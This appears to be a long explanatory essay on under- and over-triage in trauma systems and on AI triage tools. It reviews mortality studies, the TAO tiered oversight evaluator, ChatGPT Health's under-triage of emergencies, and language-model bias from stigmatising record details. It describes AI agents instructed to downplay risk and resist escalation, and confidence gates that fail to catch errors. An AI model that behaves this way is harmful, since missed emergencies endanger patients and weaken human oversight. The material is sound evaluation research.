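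| Setting | Severely injured without a full team | Share of severely injured patients | Share of patients without a full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, old criteria | 50 of 93 | 53.8% | 4.8% |
| Sweden, new criteria | 39 of 79 | 49.4% | 7.1% |
| Ohio, one centre | 363 of 565 | 64.2% | 21.7% |
| Germany and Switzerland, 12 centres | 40 of 261 | 15.3% | 1.4% |

Under the old criteria, Sweden met the 5% goal as calculated with the matrix, even though more than half of severely injured patients were not treated by a full trauma team. Under the new criteria, the result was better by one formula and worse by the other, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

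Norway counts a patient as under-triaged only if no trauma team was waiting. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* (Ringdal, Holm and Røise, 2025) reports that this happened to 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients in 2023, or 24.0%. The rate was higher for women (29.7%) than for men (21.7%). Because these patients have no activation record, hospitals have to look for them in dispatch logs, emergency department records and diagnosis codes. Of Norway's 38 trauma hospitals, 28 search systematically, seven search less thoroughly and three don't search, so those three will appear to have very few under-triaged patients.

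Better field assessment may reduce under-triage but increase over-triage. *A regional trauma system to optimize the pre-hospital triage of trauma patients* (Bouzat, Ageron and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,572 patients whom physicians in the French Alps had graded at the scene with 856 who had no grade. Among the severely injured, 17.6% of graded patients went first to a Level III hospital, against 37.2% of those without a grade. Among the less injured, 76.6% of graded patients went to a Level I or II centre, against 57.3% of those without a grade. These over-triage rates are percentages of all less injured patients. The College's formula would instead calculate the percentage of patients sent to the larger centres who were less injured, which is about 52% for graded patients and 45% for those without a grade.

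Medical assessment at the scene, and not just the grades, could explain much of the difference in under-triage between patients with and without a grade. More than half of the patients without a grade had seen no physician at the scene. Under-triage in that group was 42%, compared with 13% among ungraded patients who had seen one. The grades also left considerable uncertainty about severity, since 31% of patients in the mildest group, C, turned out to be severely injured.

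Reductions in under-triage don't always last. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured patients in Ontario and found that new field criteria coincided with an immediate 15.2% fall in under-triage. The rate then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years.

Bouzat and colleagues cite an under-triage rate of only 1% in Paris, where emergency physicians also triage patients at the scene, and suggest that the dense urban setting helps. But the Taipei study concludes that no trauma system covering all of a region's hospitals meets the Dutch or American limit while keeping over-triage acceptable.

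### Who needed the team?

These rates all depend on who counts as needing the team, and the severity score is an imperfect guide. Schellenberg describes a patient stabbed in the main artery of the thigh, who needs blood and an operating room at once. Early pressure on the wound may keep the vital signs normal, and a single localised injury can score low. Another patient, with three broken ribs, a moderate organ injury and a broken shin, may score above 16 without needing anything urgent.

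Düsing and colleagues applied both definitions to the same 3,754 patients and the same ambulance crew decisions. By severity score, 261 patients needed the trauma team and 15.3% of them didn't get it. When they instead counted anyone who met at least one criterion of need, which in this type of definition can include blood transfusion or mechanical ventilation, 764 patients needed the team and 35.9% didn't get it. Over-triage fell from about 77% to 50% of activations by their counts.

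A narrower definition can make under-triage look much smaller. At the Ohio hospital, 145 of the 363 patients in the table had a partial team, so only 38.6% of the severely injured had no team at all. Dunham and colleagues found that 218 (21.1%) of the 1,031 patients who received only a consultation were severely injured, but only 101 (9.8%) also died, spent at least two days in intensive care or stayed in hospital for more than five days. Most of the 101 were at least 70 years old or had other illnesses, so it's uncertain how much a trauma team would have helped them. At Schellenberg's own hospital, 14% of under-triaged patients needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding, or died.

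An under-triage rate therefore measures how often triage misses patients who meet a chosen definition of need. It gives little information about harm unless someone also tracks what happened to those patients. A service has to choose its definition before it sets a limit, because a 5% limit on patients with a high severity score would require different triage criteria from a 5% limit on patients who needed urgent treatment.

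### What over-triage costs

Schellenberg cites an American study that put the cost of over-triage at more than $130 million. Much of the burden falls on staff. German guidelines require at least two surgeons and an anaesthesiologist for every activation, along with nurses and radiology staff. Düsing and colleagues' counts imply about 750 activations for patients below the severity cut-off across 12 hospitals, each observed for three months. That is roughly 21 per hospital per month, or about 13 under the broader definition of need.

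Brune and colleagues note that needless activations are a particular strain outside normal working hours, when fewer staff are available. Even after the German guideline changed, 21% of the patients who triggered an activation in Essen didn't need to stay in hospital. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* points out that over-triage can also reduce local ambulance cover.

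One needless activation on a quiet afternoon may take up only staff time, but ten in the same hour could occupy the surgeons and operating rooms that severely injured patients need, delaying their care. For this reason the College, which generally gives priority to reducing under-triage in its 2014 edition, says there that hospitals should minimise over-triage in disasters and mass-casualty events, when it can affect survival.

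The harm from a needless escalation therefore depends on how busy the next tier is, much like the shadow price of a review under a fixed budget. Criteria that suit an ordinary day may send too many patients to the full team after a train crash, even though a missed injury is just as dangerous then.

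## Deaths associated with under-triage

How much worse under-triage is than over-triage depends on how many of the under-triaged patients who died would have survived with the right level of care. That number is much harder to establish than the number of deaths. None of the studies below assigned patients at random, so each compares groups that ambulance crews and hospitals had already sorted by how ill the patients looked.

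### Patients treated without a full team

*Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* covers 2,221 severely injured patients whom ambulances brought to Ullevål University Hospital in Oslo between 2001 and 2007. Within 30 days, 42 of the 219 patients without a trauma team died (19%), compared with 316 of the 2,002 with one (16%). The odds of death were 1.27 times as high without a team (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.81), so chance could explain the difference. Adjusting for the Injury Severity Score raised the odds ratio to 2.34 (1.59 to 3.43).

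Adjustment raised the ratio because the patients without a team generally had less severe injuries. They would be expected to die less often than the patients with a team, but they died slightly more often. The invented figures below show the effect.

| | With a team | Without a team |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe injuries | 25 of 500 died (5%) | 9 of 80 died (11%) |
| More severe injuries | 135 of 500 died (27%) | 10 of 20 died (50%) |
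| All patients | 160 of 1,000 died (16%) | 19 of 100 died (19%) |

In each of the first two rows, patients without a team die about twice as often as patients with one. The overall gap is only three percentage points because most patients without a team are in the lower-risk row.

Age works in the opposite direction, and the Oslo researchers didn't adjust their mortality figures for it. Of the patients without a team, 34% were over 70, compared with 7% of those with one. Suppose that the team made no difference to mortality at any age, and that 40% of the patients over 70 died. About 14% of the younger patients must then have died to give the 16% mortality seen among those with a team. At those rates, about 23% of the patients without a team would have died because more of them were over 70, which is more than the 19% observed. Adjusting for both age and severity would probably give an odds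 ratio below 2.34, though it's hard to say how far below.

The most quoted figures come from *Noncompliance with American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma recommended criteria* (Tignanelli, Vander Kolk and colleagues, 2018), a study of 51,792 adults at 29 trauma centres in Michigan. The researchers could check four of the six criteria that then required a full trauma team, including a coma score below 9. Mortality was 30% among under-triaged patients who met a criterion, 21% among those who met one and were not under-triaged, and 4% among under-triaged patients who met none.

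Tignanelli and colleagues counted patients as under-triaged only if they had no full team and a severity score above 15. Across all patients who met no criterion, the published counts give a mortality of 1.7%. Brune and colleagues mistakenly describe the 4%, which covers only under-triaged patients, as the mortality of that whole group. The 30% and 21% aren't directly comparable, because everyone in the first group was severely injured, while the second included many people with lesser injuries. The next table, calculated from the published counts, divides the patients who met a criterion in two ways.

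| Patients who met a criterion | Number | Died | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged (severe injury, no full team) | 728 | 217 | 30% |
| All others | 5,352 | 1,141 | 21% |
| No full team, any severity | 2,039 | 301 | 15% |
| Full team, any severity | 4,041 | 1,057 | 26% |

Among all patients who met a criterion, those without a full team died less often than those with one. Restricting the comparison to severe injuries probably wouldn't reverse this. If less severely injured patients died at the same rate with a full team as without, mortality among the severely injured would be roughly 37% with a full team and 30% without. Staff are more likely to call the team for a patient who seems close to death. Because of this confounding by indication, the higher mortality doesn't mean that trauma teams are harmful.

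A comparison between hospitals partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on which patients within a hospital got the team. Tignanelli and colleagues divided the 29 centres by how consistently they followed the criteria. The odds of death at the more consistent centres were 0.8 times those at the others, after adjustment for age, sex, race, severity score, coma score and blood transfusion. This is better evidence than the 30% and 21% figures, but Tignanelli and colleagues acknowledge that the more consistent centres may also give better care in other ways.

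Other studies found no harm from treating severely injured patients without a trauma team. Düsing and colleagues followed 261 such patients in Germany and Switzerland. Within 48 hours, 2 of the 40 treated without a team had died (5%), compared with 24 of the 221 treated with one (about 11%). The patients without a team were less severely injured, with a median severity score of 17 compared with 22, and 7.5% needed emergency surgery, compared with 33%. All 12 hospitals were top-level centres where the same staff treated patients whether or not the team was activated, so under-triage may have done these patients little harm. With only two deaths among 40 patients, the true mortality without a team could also plausibly be from under 1% to about 17%.

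Brune and colleagues studied the change in Germany's activation criteria in Essen. None of the under-triaged patients died, but there were only four in two years, and one was a child with less serious injuries whom the hospital sent to intensive care under its monitoring rules for children. Even if half of such patients usually died, a group of four would have no deaths about 6% of the time.

Chien, Yiang and colleagues (2022), in *Association of In-Hospital Mortality and Trauma Team Activation*, studied 11,946 patients at a hospital in Taiwan and found no overall link between trauma team activation and death after adjusting for severity and the cause of injury. Among the severely injured, however, the adjusted odds of death were 1.8 times as high with the team as without it. As in Michigan, the most likely explanation is that staff called the team for patients who were in more danger than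 one would expect from their scores.

### Patients taken to the wrong hospital

Holst, Perman and colleagues (2016), in *Undertriage of Trauma-Related Deaths in U.S. Emergency Departments*, estimated that 18,464 adults died of trauma in American emergency departments in 2010, 44.5% of them at hospitals that weren't trauma centres. In an editorial on that work, *Trauma Triage and Trauma System Performance*, Johnson (2016) cautions that under-triage can't be assumed to have caused the deaths. The count also excludes survivors, so it can't show whether patients at non-trauma centres were more likely to die.

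Studies that do include survivors mostly favour trauma centres. *Mortality of trauma patients treated at trauma centers compared to non-trauma centers* reports that international research links treatment at trauma centres to a 15% to 32% reduction in mortality among severely injured patients. In *Undertriage after severe injury among United States trauma centers*, Polites, Leonard and colleagues (2018) analysed 348,394 severely injured American adults and found that the odds of death were 1.32 times as high after under-triage.

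The way Polites and colleagues defined under-triage may have inflated that result. They counted patients as under-triaged if they either died or received their main treatment outside a Level I or II centre. A patient who died at a small hospital would count, but one who survived long enough to be transferred to a Level I centre would not. Some of the small hospitals' survivors would therefore improve the trauma centres' figures.

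Haas, Stukel and colleagues (2012), in *The mortality benefit of direct trauma center transport*, avoided this problem by grouping patients by the first hospital they reached, even if they later moved, and by including deaths in emergency departments. They studied 6,341 vehicle occupants severely injured in crashes. To deal with confounding, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects where patients go but has no other influence on whether they survive. This method can account for unrecorded differences between patients if the chosen factor meets that condition.

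Haas and colleagues found that patients taken directly to a trauma centre had 0.58 times the odds of death at 24 hours (95% interval 0.41 to 0.84), and 0.68 times the odds at 48 hours, compared with patients taken first to another hospital. At 7 and 30 days, they found only a trend in the same direction. Trauma centres may have postponed some deaths instead of preventing them, or later deaths from other causes may have obscured a lasting benefit. More than half of the patients who first went to another hospital were moved to a trauma centre within 24 hours, which would have reduced the difference in care.

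Children provide a useful comparison because few of them are frail. In *Effect of under triage on early mortality after major pediatric trauma*, Ageron, Porteaud and colleagues (2021) studied 1,143 children in the French Alps, of whom 547 needed specialised care such as intensive care or a transfusion. A third of those 547 were under-triaged, meaning they first went to a hospital other than the region's one Level I paediatric centre. The researchers estimated each child's chance of being under-triaged, called a propensity score, from age, vital signs, coma score and injury severity. When they matched children with similar scores, under-triage was associated with a 3.1 percentage point increase in the risk of death within 24 hours (95% interval 0.8 to 5.4). When they weighted all the children by their scores, the increase was 6.0 points (1.3 to 10.7).

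These estimates are based on only 19 deaths. An increase of 3.1 to 6.0 percentage points among about 180 under-triaged children would mean 6 to 11 extra deaths, but two of the researchers judged that only three of the 25 deaths in hospital were preventable. The result also depended on the definition of need. When Ageron and colleagues defined need as a severity score above 15, matching gave a similar increase of 3 points, but the interval ran from −2.1 to 8.1 and so included zero.

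The largest contrary study, *Comparison of survival outcomes among older adults with major trauma* (Nguyen and Sanghavi, 2023), used claims for more than 300,000 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. After adjustment, 30-day mortality was 2.2 percentage points higher at Level I trauma centres than at similarly sized hospitals with no trauma designation. There was no significant difference among patients who came by ambulance, for whom the researchers could also adjust for care before arrival. The higher mortality in the main analysis may therefore reflect differences between patients that it did not account for. The study excluded hospitals with few major trauma patients, so its results do not show whether a small hospital would do as well.

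### Age, frailty and treatment limits

In Norway's trauma registry, under-triage deaths are closely tied to age. Ringdal and colleagues report that 38 of the 254 under-triaged patients in 2023 died (15%). Of those 38, 36 were over 64, and 37 had been hurt in low-energy falls, such as a trip at home. A severely injured 85-year-old may die from pneumonia or heart failure weeks after such a fall, and having a surgeon present when the patient arrived might not have prevented the death.

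An earlier American study also found no difference in mortality between trauma centres and other hospitals for severely injured older patients. Kristan Staudenmayer, a surgeon who took part in the study, told Physician's Weekly that some older patients probably do benefit, but that deaths among people too frail to survive anywhere make them hard to identify. An average effect of zero among older patients could therefore hide a benefit for some of them.

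Some patients, or their families and doctors, also decide against aggressive treatment. Both under-triaged patients who died in the German and Swiss study were at least 90 and had a severe head injury. Düsing and colleagues couldn't tell whether patients like these had no team because someone had already limited their treatment or because the crew hadn't recognised the injury. In the first case, the team was missing because the patient was expected to die, so its absence didn't cause the death. A registry that doesn't record decisions to limit treatment will count both cases as under-triage.

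### Survivor bias and late severity scores

Some comparisons favour one group because its members had to survive long enough to join it. *The influence of inter-hospital transfers on mortality in severely injured patients* examined 1,065 severely injured Dutch patients whom ambulances had taken to lower-level centres. Hospitals later transferred 322 of them to a higher-level centre. The transferred patients had about a quarter of the others' risk of dying within 24 hours (relative risk 0.26) and about two-thirds of the others' risk of dying within 30 days (0.65). But a patient who dies in the first hour can't be transferred, so some of this advantage would appear even if transfer did nothing.

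Studies that use only trauma centres' records have the opposite problem. *Direct transport vs secondary transfer to level I trauma centers* traced 43 road-accident victims in the Paris region who died in non-specialised hospitals. Comparing only the direct and transferred patients at the trauma centres would leave out all 43 and make under-triage look safer than it was. Eraifej, Attwood and Lawrence's *Adjusted 30-day mortality is not significantly affected by direct transport* has the same limitation. It compared 843 head-injury patients taken directly to a British trauma centre with 359 who came through another hospital, but did not include patients who died at the first hospital.

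The severity score creates a different problem because it counts only diagnosed injuries. If a patient without a team has fewer scans or dies before being scanned, some injuries may go unrecorded. The score will then be too low, and adjusting for it will make the death look more surprising than it was, which exaggerates the harm of under-triage. If the score falls below 16, many studies will exclude the patient and so miss a death that under-triage may have caused.

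The Oslo researchers dealt with the second problem by counting anyone who died of trauma within 30 days as severely injured, whatever their score. A frail patient who died after a modest injury was therefore included in the comparison, while a similar patient who survived might not be. The rule applied to patients both with and without a team, but it makes modest injuries look deadlier than they are and so weakens the adjustment for severity.

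### The size of the asymmetry

Under-triage probably causes some deaths, mostly in the first two days and among patients with an injury that urgent treatment can fix. Haas and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, and the results for children are consistent with it. The evidence that under-triage raises mortality in older patients is much weaker, although they make up a large share of under-triaged patients.

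The size of the effect is very uncertain. If the Oslo odds ratio were entirely causal, a team would have reduced deaths among the under-triaged patients from 19% to about 9%, lowering the chance of death by about 10 percentage points. The French estimates for children are 3 to 6 points. Düsing and colleagues found no loss of survival, but they studied hospitals where one would expect the loss to be small.

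Tignanelli and colleagues calculated that if the Michigan centres had always followed the criteria, they would have under-triaged 728 fewer patients over three years but activated a full team needlessly 1,311 more times, or about 15 more times per centre per year. If a full team lowers a severely injured patient's risk of death by 1 percentage point, following the criteria would have prevented about 7 deaths, with roughly 180 needless activations for each. At 10 points, it would have prevented about 73 deaths, with 18 needless activations for each, and most people would probably accept either ratio.

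The case for the Swiss crash criterion is less clear. It caused about 32 needless activations for each severely injured patient it caught. If catching such a patient reduces the risk of death by 10 percentage points, preventing one death would take about 320 needless activations. If the reduction is 1 point, it would take about 3,200. People who agree about the value of a life could therefore disagree about this criterion because they believe different studies.

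The error-cost ratio varies in the same way. If a service would accept 1,000 needless activations to prevent one death, missing a patient is as bad as 10 needless activations if under-triage raises the risk of death by 1 percentage point, and as bad as 100 if it raises the risk by 10 points. So the mortality studies support treating under-triage as the worse error, but they leave the ratio uncertain by at least a factor of ten. They also leave out disability, and including it would raise the ratio.

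### Who is missed

Severely injured patients who go without a trauma team tend to be older, to have fallen, to have normal vital signs or to have an isolated head injury. In Oslo, the odds of under-triage were 5.4 times as high for patients over 70 as for those under 55, and 4.9 times as high after a fall as after other injuries, with other factors held constant. Women were also missed more often, but adjusting for age and the other factors removed most of that difference. On arrival, 71% of the under-triaged patients had normal scores for breathing, blood pressure and consciousness. None of the 40 under-triaged patients in the German and Swiss study had low blood pressure, and 42.5% had an isolated head injury, compared with 16% of those who got the team. In Taiwan, isolated brain injuries made up more than half of the severe cases without a team.

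These patients are in danger but don't fit the pattern people associate with it. An 80-year-old who slipped in the kitchen and is still talking may be bleeding inside the skull, yet looks less like a trauma patient than an unhurt young driver pulled from a wrecked car. An AI evaluator's first tier could miss the danger of the force-push described earlier for the same reason.

Calling the full team for every older person who falls would catch more of these patients, but it might not save many. When Tignanelli and colleagues presented their results, the surgeon Forrest Fernandez objected that older patients rarely need urgent intervention and that the extra activations would harm other seriously ill patients. A rule may therefore do more good if it targets the patients most harmed by being missed rather than those missed most often.

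New criteria may not be the main remedy for under-triage. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* reports that 60% of under-triaged patients met at least one of the absolute criteria for activating the trauma team, and that 90% met some criterion when those for special groups were included. Almost none met the criterion based on how the injury happened, which is often the first thing a dispatcher learns. For half of the under-triaged patients, information that should have led to activation was potentially available before they reached the hospital, but it's not known whether that information reached the person who decides.

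## Tiered oversight and AI triage in medicine

A nurse worried about a patient can call a doctor, who can call a specialist. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built an AI evaluator on this pattern. Their system, TAO, uses language-model agents that play clinical roles in three tiers to judge the safety of medical queries and cases.

### How TAO escalates a case

1. A recruiter reads the case and chooses the roles it needs, such as nurse, cardiologist or ethicist.
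2. A router assigns each recruited agent to a tier and sends the case to the first agents.
3. Each agent returns a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case and agree on a joint flag.
4. If any agent raises its flag, or the tier's consensus is to escalate, TAO offers the case to the next tier.
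5. The next tier can accept the case or reject it. A rejected case goes back down with feedback.
6. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the assessment.

Step 4 makes escalation easy, but step 5 makes it harder. Suppose that each of three first-tier agents flags 70% of the cases that need escalation and 10% of the others. If their errors are independent, at least one agent flags 97% of the cases that need it and 27% of the rest. If the second tier then accepts 90% of the necessary escalations and 30% of the needless ones, it reviews 88% of the cases that need escalation and 8% of the rest. Rejection prevents many needless reviews, but it also loses about a tenth of the cases that needed one. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because every agent in the main experiments ran on the same language model with different instructions. Three agents may therefore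 catch few more cases than one.

The recruiter and router also limit escalation before any agent has given an opinion. TAO doesn't add agents once a case is under way, so if the router put none in the next tier, agents can't escalate the case there. A case that looks simple at first can therefore stay in the first tier even if an agent there flags it.

TAO's escalation rule contains no error costs. Kim and colleagues write that the agents consider context in their reasoning, but that the system uses no explicit multipliers or risk thresholds. The agents do assess risk separately from confidence, so the stakes can influence whether they flag a case. When agents asked for a human review despite a confidence above 0.90, they had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. A confidence gate at 0.9 would have let those cases exit early.

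This improves on a gate that ignores the stakes, but an operator can't set it to a chosen error-cost ratio. A hospital that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm could only reword the agents' instructions and see what happened. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely in how readily they escalated, so the same wording might produce very different miss rates in two models.

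### TAO's results

Kim and colleagues compared TAO with ten other methods on five benchmarks. The table gives the results when every method used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The multi-agent column covers systems in which several agents vote, debate or take on medical roles.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best single agent | Best other multi-agent system | TAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSafetyBench | Responses to unethical medical requests | 4.56 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
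| Red teaming | Appropriate answers to adversarial medical prompts | 57.9% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on health | 91.3% | 89.1% | 92.0% |
| Medical Triage | Choices that match a specified ethical attribute | 57.1% | 57.1% | 62.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Resistance to harmful image and text pairs | 89.2% | 87.4% | 90.3% |

TAO came first on all five with this model, and on four when Kim and colleagues compared it with each rival's best result on any of three models. Most of the leads are small, and only the Medical Triage lead is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty in the two scores.

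That benchmark tests whether a system can choose the action that fits a given ethical attribute in a dilemma about allocating scarce care. Despite its name, it doesn't measure under-triage, so a system could do well on it and still send home a patient who is having a heart attack.

Kim and colleagues describe the MedSafetyBench scores as harmfulness scores, where lower is safer, but their comparison treats higher as better. If the description were right, TAO would be the least safe of the 11 methods. They probably reversed the scale without updating the description, but one of their main findings about the first tier depends on higher scores being safer.

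Kim and colleagues found this by removing agents one tier at a time and rerunning MedSafetyBench. Safety fell most when they removed the three first-tier agents and least when they removed the single third-tier agent. They conclude that the first tier is a critical filter. But the comparison is uneven, because removing three agents could reduce safety more than removing one, whichever tier they are in.

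A second experiment changed the order of the models. Putting the strongest model in the first tier and weaker ones above it was almost as safe as using the strongest model everywhere, and safer than the usual order, which puts the weakest model first. Kim and colleagues report that putting the strongest model first improved performance by more than 2%. The result fits how TAO works, since a later tier can't correct a miss that the first tier never flags. But this arrangement gives up much of the saving that makes tiers attractive, because the strongest model has to read every case.

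To test the effect of a first judge that plays down danger, Kim and colleagues also added agents told to favour low-risk ratings, justify underreaction and resist escalation. TAO's safety score fell as the share of these agents grew, but it stayed above the scores of two other multi-agent systems. In another comparison, TAO did only slightly better than a single agent that played all the tiers' roles, so much of its benefit may come from the role instructions.

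In a further study, doctors' feedback raised TAO's accuracy on medical triage from 40% to 60%. The gain is large, but TAO still got two in five cases wrong with a doctor's help.

### The ChatGPT Health evaluation

An AI system that advises patients directly often has no second tier. If it tells someone to wait two days, nobody else reviews the advice unless the patient asks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Over the following days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues asked it how urgently fictional patients needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

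They wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results, vital signs or examination findings. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

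Three doctors independently set the right answers using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. Half of the cases were clear, with one correct level, and the rest were borderline, with two acceptable levels. The table gives Ramaswamy and colleagues' results for the clear cases.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
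| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| All clear cases | 15 | 480 | 66.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 9.0% of the clear cases but more than half of the emergencies. Including the borderline cases lowers the overall rate to 4.8%. Most borderline cases could have gone either to the emergency department or to a doctor within two days, so either answer counted as correct.

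The 51.6% under-triage rate is much less certain than is usual for 64 responses, because the responses cover only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those responses. The under-triage rate across all six illnesses is 17%, and a different choice of six could give a very different figure.

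Extreme urgency alone doesn't seem to explain the failures. The four added emergencies had unmistakable signs, while the asthma and the ketoacidosis were dangerous mainly because of how they were likely to progress. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It sent most of the ketoacidosis patients to the emergency department, but in most of its five wrong answers it named the illness and still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

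ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the patients who could have stayed at home when it had no test results or examination findings, but 34.4% when it had them. The same data didn't help in the two original emergencies, where under-triage was 46.9% without the data and 56.2% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred in the version of the case with laboratory results.

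### Confidence and crisis warnings

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked ChatGPT Health to state its confidence, which averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. Within a given case, confidence didn't predict whether an answer was right.

A confidence gate would therefore have been a poor safeguard. If the scores followed a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, a gate set at 75% would have escalated about 45% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. The model wrote out these confidence levels when asked. Other gates read probabilities directly from a model, and those may be more informative.

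ChatGPT Health had one automatic safeguard, a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario included no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results, though the results had no bearing on the danger.

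Whether the banner appeared was hardly related to whether the patient had identified a method, which is a sign of higher risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted it in 16 of 96 responses (17%) for patients who had identified one and 25 of 128 (20%) for those who hadn't, and almost all of the second group's banners came from a single scenario. These counts are too weak to support their claim that the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk, but the lack of a clear relationship is still a problem in a safeguard meant to catch the gravest cases.

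### Objections to the evaluation

OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, but that it can "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Emergency referral is also a main theme of HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark. Advice on urgency is therefore part of the product's purpose, even if OpenAI didn't design it for emergencies.

Reviewers of the paper also objected that patients don't write like doctors, and that people in an emergency may call an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their tidy, complete descriptions probably made the task easier, so real performance is likely to be worse. That is plausible, but the test instructions also removed a useful option. They required ChatGPT Health to rely on a single message and choose one letter, even if it would normally ask a question. In a real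 conversation, it could ask whether the patient's breathing was getting worse, which was the most important information in the asthma case.

A reviewer also pointed out that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests, since the variants made little difference to most answers. One exception was a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, 13.3% of answers shifted with such a remark, compared with 3.3% without one. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender, but the data were too sparse to rule out an important one.

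The results describe one product at one time. The study's log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini, but the added emergencies, tested on 27 January, may have been given to a different version than the original cases were. Newer models may do better on the asthma case, but better average performance wouldn't show that they do.

### Details that lower a patient's priority

Irrelevant, stigmatising details in medical records can change a triage decision, just as a relative's remark can. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center studied this effect in a paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took real emergency records from two American hospitals and paired patients who had looked similarly ill on arrival. They asked three open-source language models which patient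 in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. With neutral records, all three chose the higher-risk patient well over half the time.

The researchers then added details to the records and counted how often the choice changed. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that they made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department shifted a model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Both figures are the worst results among the models and hospitals. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

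Some of these changes could be reasonable. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients with similar symptoms, a good judge would give them slightly lower priority on average. Because the researchers added the label to a patient who was known to deteriorate, even a sound adjustment would look like an error.

The effect of wording is harder to defend. Alexander reports that stigmatising descriptions did more harm than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. In one pair, the neutral version was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the stigmatising one described heroin injection that day. The two differ in medical facts as well as tone, but recent heroin injection is, if anything, a reason for more medical concern, so it shouldn't lower a patient's priority.

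A second tier that reads the same record could make the same mistake. To guard against this, an evaluator could have one tier judge the vital signs and symptoms without the patient's history, then escalate any case where the history lowers the priority. This would also mean extra reviews of patients whose history really is reassuring.

### What average accuracy conceals

Many studies of AI triage report a single measure of overall performance. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. Four of them, on predicting critical illness or deterioration in adults, had a pooled AUC of 0.874. This means that a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill would get a higher risk score than one who didn't about 87% of the time. The AUC doesn't show how many critically ill patients a model will miss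 at the threshold a hospital chooses, and Ashour and El-Banna found that studies often left out results at particular thresholds.

Researchers estimated how AI triage might affect 10,000 emergency visits. In their scenarios, it would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and cause 45 to 120 more needless escalations. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends do too, each miss avoided would take three or four extra escalations. In the least favourable combination, 120 extra escalations for 12 fewer misses, it would take ten. Most emergency departments would probably accept either ratio, but these are projections, and no hospital has observed these effects.

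The mix of cases can also make accuracy misleading. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models. The models generally recognised emergencies well and more often confused home observation with routine appointments. Half of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care, so the models' strength on emergencies raised the average considerably. Emergencies are presumably rare among a chatbot's ordinary users. If they make up 1% of cases, a system that misses half of them loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

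AI triage may work better as an aid to a nurse than as a replacement. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study in which nurses using an AI tool identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The nurses could still overrule the tool after seeing the patient.

### How nurses compare

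More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index. A nurse assigns each patient a level from I, the most urgent, to V, based on vital signs, apparent danger and the number of tests and treatments the patient will probably need. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals with what happened to the patients afterwards.

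By the study's definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. But they had not assigned level I or II to 34.1% of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention. The next table compares these figures with those for ChatGPT Health.

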